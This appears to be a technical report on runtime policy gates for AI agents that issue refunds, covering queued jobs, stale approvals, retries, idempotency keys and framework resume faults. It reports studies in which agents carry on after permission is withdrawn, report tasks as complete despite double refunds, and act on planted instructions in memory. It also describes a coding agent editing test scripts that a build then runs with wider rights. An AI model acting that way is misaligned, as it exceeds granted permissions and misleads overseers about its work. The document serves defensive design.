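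Three of the four airline rules concern cancellations, baggage and the number of passengers. A tool could check these using the request and the booking database. The fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it, and checking that requires knowledge of the agent's session. Most of the improvement came from the cancellation rule, so the most useful check in this test could have been built into the tool.

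### When the check cannot run

Reddy and colleagues let their checks fail open. If a check crashes, the harness records the error and allows the call, so that a bug in the check doesn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a wrong booking harms no one. In the shop, the provider would pay any refund request that crashes the gate. An agent that keeps trying slightly different arguments could produce such a request by accident.

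Designs for production mostly fail closed. The Redpanda proxy refuses the call if it can't establish the agent's identity, load the policy or evaluate it. Silverlock calls for the harness and the network to fail independently where possible, so that a bug in the harness leaves the network's rules in force. The harness and the network still depend on a shared system for the task's policy and current restrictions. If that system fails open, it can remove both protections at once, so Silverlock requires it to fail closed.

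Refusing everything blocks more work the closer the check is to the effect. If the hook fails closed, only the support agent is unable to issue refunds, but if the refund service fails closed, nobody can issue them. The shop can probably accept that, because a refund can wait until the service is back and then go through the same check. A customer who waits a day for $80 will be annoyed, but the shop may never recover $14,000 sent to the wrong card.

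Each additional check is another component that can go down. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that makes one decision and enforces it at up to four layers: network, identity, endpoint and data. An action goes ahead only if every applicable layer confirms it. If two layers fail independently and each is available 99.9% of the time, both are available about 99.8% of the time. Refunds would then stop for roughly 17.5 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for one layer.

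### What the check costs in time

Published measurements give little reason to leave out a check to save time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to decide, measured at the server, and 0.72 milliseconds measured by the agent's program, which includes the hook and communication with the server. Yuan and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, and put a typical model response at one to 30 seconds. Microsoft reports that evaluating a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond in its own benchmark.

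Most of this time goes on communication and storage. SoundGate, the gate in *Stop Means Stop*, takes about 290 nanoseconds to decide inside one process and about 53 microseconds with a local round trip. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) puts its decision time at under one microsecond, but estimates 0.1 to 5 milliseconds for each exchange with the database that holds its records. The shop's daily cap needs a shared total, so delays of a few milliseconds are likely wherever the shop puts the check. These figures don't cover a refund service in a distant data centre, which would take longer.

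Refusing an action can add much more time to a run than deciding whether to allow it. In FORGE's test of planted instructions, the average run grew from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the rules, partly because of extra calls to the model after FORGE had blocked something.

*ZeroGate* shortens the last step by moving the review earlier. A reviewer approves one exact action and signs a short-lived pass. When the action is due, a local gate checks that it still matches the pass. The gate then marks the pass as used, updates any limits and records the decision in a single database transaction.

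The test made 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The figures for the final step are the times within which 95% of attempts finished.

| Workers at once | Final step, approval on demand | Final step, approval prepared | Average total time, on demand | Average total time, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
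| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

*ZeroGate* acknowledges that the whole process became slower even though the final step became faster, because the prepared actions had to wait in a batch. Preparing a pass makes sense only if the action has to wait anyway and its details are already fixed. The nightly batch might qualify, since the shop knows in the afternoon which returned goods it will refund at 2 a.m. A live chat doesn't, because nobody knows the amount until the model proposes it. The record of used passes also has to be shared, because two regional databases that don't coordinate could each accept a copy of the same pass.

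### A rule for combining two positions

If the request and shared records are enough to decide whether an action follows a rule, the shop should enforce that rule at the last point it controls before the action takes effect. Only rules that depend on the agent's history belong near the agent. A check near the agent may block or hold an action, but only the check at the last point may let it proceed.

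Under this rule, the refund service enforces both existing limits on all seven routes. It looks up the supervisor's approval for anything above $100 and reserves the amount against the $5,000 cap. A hook in the support agent handles checks that require the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a refund or whether the request came from text hidden in an attachment.

The refund service also has to verify that the hook's check took place. For every refund from the support agent, it should require a signed decision containing an action digest, a short fingerprint computed from the full details of the refund. A server outside the agent's process should sign the decision, because code in that process could otherwise forge the signature. The service should refuse the refund if the decision is missing or the digest doesn't match.

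The nightly batch has no conversation to check, so the refund service can't require such a decision from it. Each program therefore needs its own credential for the refund service. Otherwise, the support agent could identify itself as the batch and avoid the stricter requirement.

If the shop can build only one of the two, it should build the refund service. The service would not check the agent's reasons, but it would enforce both limits on every route, whereas a better hook would still cover only the live tool call.

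## Queues, batch workers and scheduled jobs

A refund service in front of the payment provider receives every refund, but some come from a worker that logs in under its own account and submits them hours after the decision to issue them. The service can apply the right limits to such a job only if the job records whose refund it is and what the policy check allowed.

### One job from the queue to the provider

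At 4:00 p.m. a customer reports that a $90 kettle never arrived. The support agent proposes a refund, the gate allows it, and the harness queues it as a job. The worker has a backlog, so the job waits for two hours. At 4:30 the courier delivers the kettle. At 5:00 a manager notices that the agent has been refunding parcels that were only late, and suspends its right to issue refunds. At 6:00 the worker sends the job to the provider, which pays the refund despite the delivery and the suspension.

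Nobody had tampered with the job, so the order, amount and card were the same at 6:00 as at 4:00. A check that compared only those details would have passed. Security engineers call this kind of stale check a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something it relied on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover the action that ran. The collection shows that both faults occur in real products, but not how common they are.

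A more careful model would not necessarily help. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain, a framework for building agents, in cases where someone withdrew permission after an approval but before the approved call ran. The framework made 28 changes without valid permission, and an added check at the receiving service refused all 28. The model had no turn between the withdrawal and the call, so it could not have stopped the call. Once the kettle job is in the queue, the model has no chance to stop it either.

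The manager's suspension also did not stop the job, because the worker used its own account, which was in good standing. This mix-up of identities is usually called the confused deputy problem. Adding a plain "requested by" field to the job would not fix it, since anyone who can write to the queue can enter any name.

### What the job has to carry

The gate should write a record of its decision into the job, and the refund service should refuse any queued refund without one.

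| Field | In the kettle job | What the refund service does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The support agent | Looks up what this agent may do now |
| Exact action | Refund $90 on order 5512 to the card that paid | Sends exactly this to the provider |
| Action digest | A fingerprint of those details | Computes it again and refuses if it differs |
| Policy version | Refund rules, version 12 | Applies the current rules if they have changed |
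| Expiry | 8 p.m. the same day | Refuses the job after that time |
| Reservation | $90 of the day's $5,000 | Confirms that the money is still set aside |
| Job number | 88213 | Accepts the job only once |

The digest alone does not protect the record, because someone who changes $90 to $900 can compute a matching digest. The gate therefore has to sign the whole record with a key that neither the agent nor the worker holds. The shop should also limit who can write to the queue. A signature doesn't stop anyone from copying a valid job, so the record needs a job number. Signing also doesn't correct a bad decision. Wang (2026) similarly notes in *Matoi*, a preprint on re-checking agent actions, that a signature shows who issued a policy but not whether that person judged correctly.

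Both sides must compute the digest from the same written form of the details. An earlier prototype of Wang's sorted field names according to the computer's language settings, so identical data containing non-English characters got different digests under US English and Swedish settings. With that bug, the shop's refund service could refuse valid refunds because its machine had different language settings.

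The harness should copy the action from the gate's decision instead of asking the model to write it out again. In a test in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), the last of four cooperating agents correctly reported that it had permission and produced a correct action. It then selected a version with an extra full stop in the record reference, and the surrounding program rejected that version. This was the only failure of its kind in 480 test runs, but a shop that queues thousands of refunds would see it occasionally.

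### What to check again before acting

Just before the money leaves, the refund service should establish that:

1. the signature is valid, the digest matches and the job has not expired;
2. nobody has used the job number before;
3. the support agent may still issue refunds;
4. the current rules still allow this refund;
5. the facts behind it still hold, which here means that the parcel is still missing;
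6. the $90 reservation is still in place.

The kettle job fails on points 3 and 5. The worker can run the same checks earlier to clear out dead jobs, but the service should repeat them regardless of the worker's result. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for agents that act on someone's behalf, has three checkpoints: when the system records the agent's proposed action, when it issues permission, and when the action takes effect. Each checkpoint rechecks the facts that can change, and an action that passes one must still pass the next.

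All the answers must also concern the same decision. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, which receives a new approval that is later withdrawn, while the approval for version 7 stays in force. A program that looks separately for "an approval in force" and "an approval for the current version" will find both, although no approval in force covers version 8. The fix is to label each piece of evidence with the decision it belongs to and reject any combination of evidence from different decisions.

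### Transaction Tokens

Companies with many internal services need a standard way to pass this information between those services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes one through the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. A Transaction Token is a small signed record that accompanies a request from service to service inside a trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls.

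When a request arrives from outside, the first service exchanges the caller's login credential for a token from a central token service. Every later service verifies the token's signature, trust domain and expiry time, and passes it on unchanged. The token records the person or program the request is for, the request's purpose, the service that asked for the token and a unique transaction number. It can also hold details that must stay fixed, such as the order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and the customer's VIP status in the draft's example. The token in that example lasts six minutes.

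That would keep the support agent's identity attached to a refund that goes straight through. It works less well for the kettle job. Tokens should last minutes or less, and according to the draft, an attacker who finds a stored one could reuse it. A service can refuse transaction numbers it has already seen, but only if all its running copies share a list of them. A token issued at 4:00 and left in the queue until 6:00 would either have expired or still be valid for an attacker to use.

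For batch and scheduled work, the draft has the worker request a new token on behalf of a particular user when it starts the job. The token service must verify the worker's identity and check that it may have a token with the requested contents, but the draft leaves the rules for doing so to each company. The request may even identify the user in unsigned data. A token service with weak checks would then let the worker obtain a token for any user it names, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

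The shop can prevent this by requiring the worker to submit the signed job record as the credential for its token request. The draft allows custom formats and forbids the token service from issuing a token for an expired credential, so a job that expires at 8 p.m. couldn't get a token at 9. The token service should also check that the agent is still allowed to issue refunds, because the draft makes that check optional.

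Transaction Tokens are close to becoming a standard but are not one yet. The IETF (2026) set 10 April as the deadline for final comments on version 8, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues published version 11 on 30 July. The working group has reached consensus and plans to submit the document for approval in December 2026. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation.

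*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes two extra fields for agents: "actor" for the agent that performs the action, and "principal" for the person or system that started the agent. A refund service could then distinguish the support agent from the employee who started it. This is an individual proposal at an earlier stage, and Raut's May update adds no new kind of token.

### Who may hand a role to a later job

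Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has long had a control that applies at a different moment, when somebody sets up the job. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a program can take on. AWS's *Grant a user permissions to pass a role to an Amazon service* explains that for most services a user passes the role once, during setup, and not each time the service uses it. The user needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to do this.

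In an AWS example, a user called Alice has no access to the company's file storage. If she can give a service a role that has access, the service can read or change the files on her behalf. An engineer in the shop who isn't allowed to issue refunds could do so in the same way, by creating a nightly job and attaching the warehouse's refund role to it. The defence is to list exactly which roles a person may pass, and to which service. AWS advises against a general permission to pass any role, because people could use it to gain rights they shouldn't have.

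PassRole has been in everyday use for years and works today, unlike Transaction Tokens, but it leaves several gaps:

- **Time.** The check happens at setup. If Alice loses the permission in March, a job that she set up in February can go on using its role.
- **Jobs without a role.** AWS can run small programs called Lambda functions. A rule that starts one passes no role, so AWS does not require PassRole from the person who creates the rule. The function itself has a policy on who may start it. A list of everyone with PassRole would therefore miss some of the people who can set up automatic jobs.
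- **Records.** AWS's audit log has no entry for PassRole itself. To find out who attached a role, an investigator has to look up the entry for the creation of the job or function.

PassRole also doesn't check what a job does. It can stop an unauthorised engineer from attaching the refund role, but it can't stop a job with that role from paying $400, or from paying after the manager has suspended the agent. The shop needs the refund service to block those payments.

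### The dispute over checking again

PassRole relies on a permission decision made at setup, perhaps months earlier, while Transaction Tokens rely on a decision for only a few minutes. Santos-Grueiro and Wang want permission to be current for every effect a job has. This stricter approach catches more unauthorized actions, but it can also leave work half done.

Checking permission at the moment of publishing prevented unauthorized releases in an experiment where coding agents fixed bugs, ran the tests and published the result. In 12 runs, someone withdrew permission to publish to the live system before the agent reached that step. A publishing service that made this check published none of the 12, while one that checked only whether the target had changed published all of them.

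The drawback appears when a job has several steps. The shop's job might first cancel a replacement kettle and then refund the customer. If the manager suspends the agent between the two steps, the customer gets neither the kettle nor the money. Wang's tests deliberately caused the same kind of outcome in 60 runs by withdrawing permission after a refund had gone out but before the job had notified the help desk. The refund stood, and the notification was never sent. In a trial with real comments on GitHub, the code-hosting site, the first comment was posted and the second was refused. Wang treats undoing the first step as a separate action that needs its own permission.

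This argument supports planning multi-step jobs better, but it is a weak reason to skip the check. The shop can run the check before the first step it can't undo, and authorise the finishing step when the job begins. In the publishing test, the instructions allowed agents to use a separate test system as a fallback. The agents published there after 11 of the 12 refusals, so the work continued without breaking the rule.

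The shop needs two kinds of suspension, one that blocks only new jobs and one that also stops jobs already under way. If the manager suspends the agent because it is moving to a different team, its half-finished jobs should probably finish, but if she suspects fraud, they should all stop.

Even a last-moment check leaves a small gap when the effect happens at another company. In 12 of Wang's test runs, permission was withdrawn after the program had committed to sending a request but before the receiver had acted on it, and the request still took effect. The shop cannot recall a refund request already on its way to the provider.

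### Selective re-checking

Wang proposes a compromise that keeps some results of the earlier check and looks up the rest. It separates what a job would do from whether the job may do it now. In the paper's example, a support job refunds $73 and notifies an internal help desk. The refund limit is normally $100, but a temporary rule has lowered it to $80.

The earlier analysis of a job still applies if somebody changes the colour theme of a dashboard, but the system has to analyse the job again if the refund amount changes from $73 to $50. If the temporary limit drops to $40, the analysis is still correct, but the $73 refund is no longer allowed. If the notification's destination changes to an outside address, the system refuses it. The system must always recheck permission, the remaining budget and the job's history, even if nothing else has changed.

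Reusing the analysis saved little time. In an early test, it took 0.04 milliseconds, against 0.08 for a simpler method that started again after any change, but the whole job took about 77 milliseconds with either method. In a later comparison, reuse cut the total time by 3.49% in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python, and for five of the 12 groups of inputs the difference could have been chance. These scripted tests used artificial tools and have not been peer-reviewed, but based on these results, the shop has little reason to build something so complicated for its refunds.

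Checking everything again takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Selective re-checking would make more sense for a job whose consequences take minutes to determine, such as a large change to a customer database.

For the shop, the choice could look like this:

| Kind of work | Rule at the time of execution |
|---|---|
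| A payment, a deletion or a message to a customer | Check everything again immediately before the effect |
| The last step of a job that has already changed something, such as the refund after a cancelled replacement | Check again, but accept a permission given for this step when the job began, unless a manager has stopped everything |
| A draft or report that the shop can throw away | Rely on the earlier decision until it expires |
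| A slow analysis of what a job would do | Reuse it while its inputs are unchanged, and look up permission and limits afresh |

### Sixty refunds of $90

A check on individual jobs can't enforce a shared limit. Suppose the nightly batch has 60 returned items to refund at $90 each. Every refund passes the $100 rule, but together they come to $5,400. If the refund service also keeps a running total, it can pay 55 of them, or $4,950. The 56th would bring the total to $5,040, so the last five have to wait.

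The running total also needs the one-step reservation that protects live refunds. Without it, two workers can both read $4,900, each pay $90 and bring the day's total to $5,080. The stored total may be only $4,990, because each worker may write back the total it calculated.

The database makes the reservation in a single operation, which adds $90 only if the result is at most $5,000 and reports whether the addition happened. It completes this operation for one worker before it starts the next worker's.

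| | Read the total, then pay | Reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Reads $4,900 and allows $90 | Raises the total to $4,990 |
| Worker B | Reads $4,900 and allows $90 | Would reach $5,080, so the database refuses |
| Paid that day | $5,080 | $4,990 |

The same operation handles the 60 refunds by succeeding 55 times and then failing. Wang tested the two-worker case with refunds of $73 each and a shared limit of $100. In all 60 runs, one refund went through and the system refused the other. The runs all repeat one scenario, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it performs under heavy traffic.

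The best time to reserve quota for a delayed job is when the job enters the queue. *AID-Guard* reserves part of the quota when it issues permission and marks it as claimed when the action takes effect. Wang's later design is similar. When the job runs, the service confirms the reservation without deducting the amount again.

Every dollar of the day's limit then has one status. On a busy afternoon, the shop's $5,000 might consist of:

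- $3,600 that the provider has confirmed as paid
- $900 in the queue
- $90 for a request to which the provider has not replied
- $410 still available

The $90 for the unanswered request has to stay reserved because the provider may have paid it. The shop can release the money for a job that expired in the queue because it knows it never sent the request. Wang accepts that an unanswered request could tie up part of a budget indefinitely, and leaves the operator and the provider to settle what happened. Whether the shop may resend an unanswered request depends on idempotency keys, which are labels that let a provider recognise a repeated request.

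A refund queued at 11:50 p.m. and paid at 12:10 a.m. counts toward the new day, so the service has to reserve the amount against the new day's limit and release the old reservation, again in one step. If the nightly batch spends $4,950 at 2 a.m., the support agent can refund only $50 for the rest of the day, so the shop may want to give the batch its own share of the limit, perhaps $3,000.

These results do not include refunds that never reach the service. In another of Wang's tests, workers took jobs from queues and changed documents, permissions and notifications. There were no unauthorised changes in the 135 runs where every route had a working check. In 45 other runs, the list of routes left out one program that wrote directly to the database. None of the three methods for placing the checks detected the omission, and the program made 45 unauthorised changes.

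### Failed jobs that somebody releases again

A dead-letter queue holds jobs that have failed too many times. An engineer can look through them, fix the cause and move them back to the main queue, often all at once. By then the jobs may be days old.

Suppose the provider has an outage on Tuesday and 40 refunds of $90 each end up in the shop's dead-letter queue. Before an engineer releases them on Thursday, some customers phone and receive their money through the staff dashboard, and the manager suspends the agent and reinstates it. If the release tool simply restarts the jobs, the shop pays up to $3,600 based on Tuesday's decisions.

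The engineer's click should not count as a new approval. She can vouch that the fault is fixed, but she probably hasn't looked at 40 orders. Each released job should keep its original principal and go through the gate again. It should get a new expiry, and a new reservation if the old one has lapsed. The service should also check whether the customer has already received the money.

Reinstating the agent should not revive the old decisions either. Wang's design handles this with a counter that goes up each time an agent's permission changes, including when someone restores it. A job from before the suspension has an old number, so it needs a fresh decision. *Transaction Tokens* similarly forbids the token service from replacing an expired token.

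It also helps to keep jobs refused by a policy check out of the dead-letter queue. If a worker records a refused $400 refund as an ordinary failure, the refund will sit in that queue with 40 others that failed because of an outage. An engineer who replays the whole batch would also retry the refused refund, and a weak check on the replay path might let it through. The worker should instead end the refused job and record the reason.

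### Scheduled agent runs

An agent can also start work by itself at set times. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, list two such mechanisms in OpenClaw: cron, which starts tasks on a schedule, and a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at regular intervals. They also warn that planted instructions can survive in an agent's memory or files and spread through automation. A scheduled run could therefore act on an instruction hidden in the agent's saved notes the day before.

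Suppose the shop's agent works through unanswered complaints at 6 a.m., three hours before the office opens. A $140 refund needs a supervisor's approval, but no supervisor is there. The gate should hold the refund until one arrives, or refuse it if it can't wait, and should never treat the lack of a reply as approval. Smaller refunds are more of a concern, because the agent could issue 55 of them at $90 each before anyone checks, without breaking either of the shop's rules.

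A lower limit for unattended runs would reduce the damage. With a limit of $450, the agent could issue five such refunds, and the rest would wait until morning. If the shop knows the exact refunds the evening before, a supervisor can approve them in advance, but approving "whatever the agent finds tomorrow" would effectively switch off the $100 rule.

Each run also needs an owner who is responsible for it. If the employee who created the schedule has changed jobs, it shouldn't keep running on her authority. The shop should check the owner's permission at the start of each run and stop the schedule if that permission has lapsed. Anyone who can edit the schedule or the stored instructions can cause refunds, so the shop should include both in its list of routes to a refund.

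The agent won't reliably notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which a permission or another fact changed partway through, with instructions that stated the permission rule. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Notices are therefore worth sending, but an unattended run should also keep the check in the refund service.

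### Build systems that run what an agent wrote

A build system is also a worker, with the code repository as its queue. When someone changes a program's source code, the build system fetches the new version, runs the tests and often installs the result. The agent can edit the tests and build instructions, so a build may later run the agent's commands under an account with far wider rights than the agent has.

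Suppose the shop lets a coding agent maintain the templates for its refund emails. The agent is allowed to edit files but has no access to payments. If it changes a test script in the same repository, the build system will run that script. If the build account holds a payment key for testing, the script could issue a refund. The agent's gate would have checked only the file edit, which was permitted.

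The shop's main defence is to keep valuable credentials away from any build that runs unreviewed code. It can test the agent's changes on a separate machine without the payment key, permission to install software or access to the internal network. Only a version that a person has reviewed should reach a build that can install it. The gate can also treat edits to build instructions and test scripts as more serious than edits to an email template, but this is less dependable because an ordinary source file may also run during a test.

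The second build must use the exact version the reviewer saw. If it fetches "the latest", the agent can add a change between the review and the build, and nobody will have approved the code that runs. The review should record the digest of the reviewed version, and the build system should reject any other version. On AWS, the shop can use the PassRole permission to limit who may attach the installation role to a build. The coding agent shouldn't have this permission, or it could create its own build and skip the review.

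## Retries and resumed runs

Reserving the money for an unanswered refund request protects the daily cap, but the system still has to decide whether to retry. Retrying could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer without a refund.

A retry also misses the policy check if the code that sends it relies on whatever the gate decided the first time.

### How one refund becomes two

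Suppose the support agent issues an $80 refund for a broken toaster. The provider pays, but the connection drops before its confirmation reaches the shop. The shop can't tell this apart from a request that never arrived, because both end in a timeout.

Queues can also cause repeats. Many offer at-least-once delivery, which means they keep handing out a job until a worker confirms that the job is finished. This prevents lost jobs, but if a worker pays a refund and crashes before confirming, the next worker gets the same job and may pay the refund again.

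Agent frameworks have a similar problem with checkpoints, which save a run's progress. If the program crashes after paying a refund but before saving the next checkpoint, the resumed run starts from a checkpoint that has no record of the refund.

The model may also propose the action again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how three families of models responded to uncertain results for 282 high-risk actions. The agent proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

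Those were proposals, and many systems would block some of them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counted duplicates that took effect, using simulated services and a hidden record of everything the services did. Over 25,930 runs, the duplication rate depended heavily on the fault. The six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of cases after a lost acknowledgement, because they usually checked before trying again. The rate rose to 56% when the timed-out request was still on its way, and to 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

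These agents had an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve. Agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so the shop can't rely on their reports to find double refunds.

In Li's test, automatic retries in client software cut the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, because the software resent the request before the model received any sign of a problem. The shop should turn off such retries for refunds and let the refund service control when requests are resent.

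### Three questions before sending again

Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, separate three questions that a resumed program has to answer:

- Is a new request permitted now?
- Could the earlier request still take effect?
- Is there saved evidence that it already did?

If a manager suspends the agent a few seconds after it requests the toaster refund, the agent is no longer allowed to send a new request, but the earlier one may have succeeded or still be on its way. If the provider's records show the refund, the shop can mark it as paid without payment permission, because no more money moves. Marla and Bhatnagar therefore treat looking up a past payment as a separate right, which the agent keeps after losing the right to make payments.

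### What an idempotency key can settle

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company uses idempotency keys, which are labels that identify repeated requests. Stripe saves its first response under the key and returns that response if the request is repeated with the same details. If the details differ, Stripe rejects the repeat.

Keys prevent most duplicates when programs use them properly. Li ran the same tests with a version of the services that accepted a key for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When a timed-out request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of them caused duplicates. The agent made up a new key for two retries, and both caused duplicates.

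The refund service, not the model, should therefore create one key for each refund and save it before the first attempt. Even then, the key isn't enough to fully answer any of the three questions.

An idempotency key does not show whether a payment is permitted. If the first $80 request never arrived, the provider will treat a repeat with the same key as a new payment and pay it, even though the manager has suspended the agent.

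As long as the provider keeps the key, an original request that arrives late and its retry produce only one refund. But the key doesn't show whether the original is still on its way or cancel it, so the original may still produce a refund after the shop decides against a retry. The provider may also delete the key. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then treat a request that reuses one as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to stop retrying after 24 hours, with the old key or a new one, and instead find out what happened to the original request.

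A key is also a poor way to get evidence, because the client has to send the payment request again to see the saved response. Stripe treats error 500, a general server failure, as an unknown outcome. If that was the saved response, a repeat with the same key returns the same error, and the client still has to look up the refund.

These rules apply to version 1 of Stripe's interface. Version 2 has a 30-day window and tries to finish failed work when it receives a retry. Other providers have their own rules, so for now the shop has to read each provider's documentation. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a common format through the IETF, but the October 2025 version was a draft set to expire on 18 April 2026.

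### Why an empty lookup proves little

An outcome lookup checks the receiving system to see whether an earlier request took effect, without sending it again. If the provider lists the toaster refund, the shop knows the request took effect. If the list is empty, the request may still be in progress, or the list may be out of date.

Li proves that lookups alone cannot guarantee exactly one effect. When a request times out and the provider has no record of it, the request may be lost for good, in which case the agent must send another to finish the task. Or the original may arrive an hour later. The agent can't tell these cases apart before the original arrives, so it sends another request in both, and in the second case the customer gets two refunds. The proof assumes that the service doesn't accept keys and that the original can arrive later than the agent is willing to wait.

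Waiting helps if the provider guarantees a short time limit. In a test where late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, which took about 50 simulated minutes on average. Attaching keys automatically gave the right result in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes. Li chose that range of delays, so the percentages don't predict how a real provider would behave.

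A misleading lookup can be worse than none. When the service had no lookup, the strongest models caused duplicates in 13% of cases with a fault and asked a person in 87%. When an action that wasn't safe to repeat had a lookup, they caused duplicates in 28% to 31% of cases with a fault, and they usually treated the empty result as correct. The refund service should therefore report "outcome unknown" to the agent instead of "no refund found".

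### What frameworks repeat after a restart

LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, resumes an interrupted run from its last recorded state. Its documentation advises developers to make steps safe to repeat and to put side effects inside "tasks", whose results the framework can save.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a contract with six properties for such systems:

1. A resumed run continues from the last recorded state.
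2. Each effect happens at most once on a branch of the run, despite crashes and resumes.
3. If someone deliberately reopens a pause with a different answer, the new branch follows that answer.
4. The framework refuses to save invalid state.
5. Only one resume can use up a pause, and stray repeats have no effect.
6. The same saved state always leads to the same decision about what to run again.

He tested five frameworks against this contract and counted effects in a record outside each framework. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat completed tasks after an approval pause, but it did repeat them after a crash, even when it had saved their results. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a run from a checkpoint doesn't repeat completed work, but version 1.15.2 did repeat it. CrewAI had rebuilt its own totals from the start, so they looked correct, and only the outside record showed the duplicate.

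The most worrying case for the shop is a corrected approval that the system ignores. In a test with a live model on LangGraph, a person approved a tool call and the tool ran once, with the value 10. When the same pause was resumed again with an edited decision, LangGraph saved the edit but used the first decision, so the tool ran again with the value 10. Khan saw the same fault in all 80 repeat runs, 40 on each of two Claude models.

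If a supervisor approved $140 and then tried to correct it to $110 in this way, the shop would pay $140 twice. Fixing LangGraph would only partly help. Under the contract, each deliberate branch may have its own effect, so the shop would then pay both $140 and $110. The refund service should give the original refund a permanent number and refuse a second payment under it. A supervisor who wanted to change an amount already sent would have to make a separate correction.

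Part of the problem is that a resume message can be ambiguous. If the same answer arrives twice, the network may have repeated it, or someone may want a second branch. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly unless the message includes something that distinguishes them.

Two programs can also resume from the same pause at once. In all ten repetitions on each of two databases, two programs used one approval and the tool ran twice. With 16 programs, it ran 16 times. Another program could reuse the approval for as long as the approved step was running. In Khan's repair, each program tries to claim the approval in the shared database before the step starts, and only one claim succeeds.

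The tests show that these faults exist in particular versions from July 2026, but not how often they occur in practice. Khan is keeping the test code private until publication, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work easily.

### Four retry policies on one refund

Marla and Bhatnagar compared four ways to recover an interrupted refund on LangGraph and Temporal, a system that resumes long-running programs after crashes. They wrote 14 schedules, each a fixed order of events. In some, the agent's permission, the policy or the refund details changed before the first request. In others, the provider's acknowledgement was lost, a payment went through after a lookup had returned nothing, or the program stopped before recording a confirmed payment.

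The experiment combined each schedule with three kinds of provider. One recognised repeated keys for a limited time, one allowed lookups but didn't recognise keys, and one did neither. With four policies and two host systems, this made 336 scripted histories, or 42 for each policy on each host, none of which involved a language model.

The test interrupted LangGraph runs by raising an error and closing the program, then started another program from the saved checkpoint. On Temporal, it killed the worker before the worker confirmed its job, and a different worker received the job after a two-second timeout. A checker then compared the program's report with a record, hidden from the recovering program, of what the provider had done. A history passed if the program respected current permissions, caused at most one refund, reported the result truthfully and kept the money reserved when the outcome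 was unknown.

Both hosts gave the same results:

| Policy after an interruption | Passed, of 42 | Reported as successful | Confirmed as successful | Refused | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry: send again with a new key, using the old permission | 30 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Re-validation: check permission, then send again with a new key | 36 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Stable key: send again with the original key | 31 | 27 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
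| Outcome lookup: look for the earlier payment and never send again | 42 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

All four policies refused the histories in which the action had become invalid before the first request, so their results differ only on the other 27.

Cached retry reported success in all 27 cases but exceeded the limit of one refund in 12. It treated a missing reply as a failed payment and sent a new request under a new key.

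Re-validation stopped repeat requests in the six histories where the agent had lost its permission, but left those refunds unresolved. In six other histories the agent still had permission, so the policy sent another request and refunded the customer a second time.

The stable key prevented some duplicates, but nine histories still ended with too many refunds because the provider either didn't recognise keys or no longer had a record of this one. The policy also sent six repeat requests after the agent had lost its permission. Some of those requests also caused duplicates, so the two counts overlap.

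Outcome lookup passed every history but left six refunds unresolved. Three involved the provider that offered no lookup. In the other three, the original request was still pending when the program checked. The program kept the money reserved in all six cases.

The results also depended on when the program saved the provider's reply. If it had saved a confirmation before the interruption, outcome lookup could finish the job even with the provider that offered no lookup. The refund service should therefore save each reply as soon as it arrives, before it updates the order or the day's total.

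This is useful evidence about how the policies fail, but the perfect score warrants some caution because Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the simulated provider and the checker. They also tested only one invented refund and no live provider. Both hosts ran the same recovery logic, so their agreement isn't surprising. The 14 schedules are not a sample of real failures, so 31 out of 42 is not an estimate of how often a stable key works.

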